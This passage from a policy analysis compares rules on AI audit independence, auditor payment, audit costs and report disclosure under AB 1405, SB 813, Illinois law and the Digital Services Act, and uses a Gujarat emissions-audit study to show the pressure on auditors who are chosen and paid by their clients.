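Companies also choose and pay their auditors under all of these laws. Illinois, SB 813 and the Digital Services Act prohibit fees that depend on the result, and the Digital Services Act also limits a platform to ten consecutive years with the same auditor. AB 1405 bars auditors from examining their own earlier work, assigning staff who held a relevant job at the client in the past year, or letting staff negotiate for a job there during the audit. Its drafters dropped a provision that would have barred auditors from accepting a client's job offer for a year after an audit. Under all of these rules, a client who dislikes the result can still hire someone else next time, which is the main pressure on an auditor.

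Wright and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Duflo and colleagues that suggests how strong this pressure can be. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. When the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. These changes might work less well for AI, because a judgment about a developer's internal controls is harder to recheck than a smokestack reading. But a state could adopt random assignment and a central fund without waiting for better standards, and none of the laws compared here does so.

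The burden of audit costs depends on the size of the company. An analysis for the California Legislature estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the state recover its costs through registration fees. If 50 auditors registered and costs were similar, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year and pass the expense on to clients. A developer with revenue above $500 million could easily afford that, but a small employer that uses a hiring tool could not, which is a reason to let it share an audit with the vendor's other customers. Shared audits need to report results for each position and employer, because combined results would hide the failures in the first row of the table.

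Redactions and confidential reports make it hard for outsiders to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, but full publication gives companies a reason to avoid learning anything that a plaintiff could use. Legislators could protect employers from lawsuits over problems that they disclose and fix, but this would make it harder for applicants to get compensation for harm already done. SB 813 takes a milder approach, in which an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it. Regulators could also receive the complete report while the public gets a version without trade secrets, as under the Digital Services Act. If New York's enforcement department received every completed audit directly, employers could no longer withhold audits whose results they disliked.
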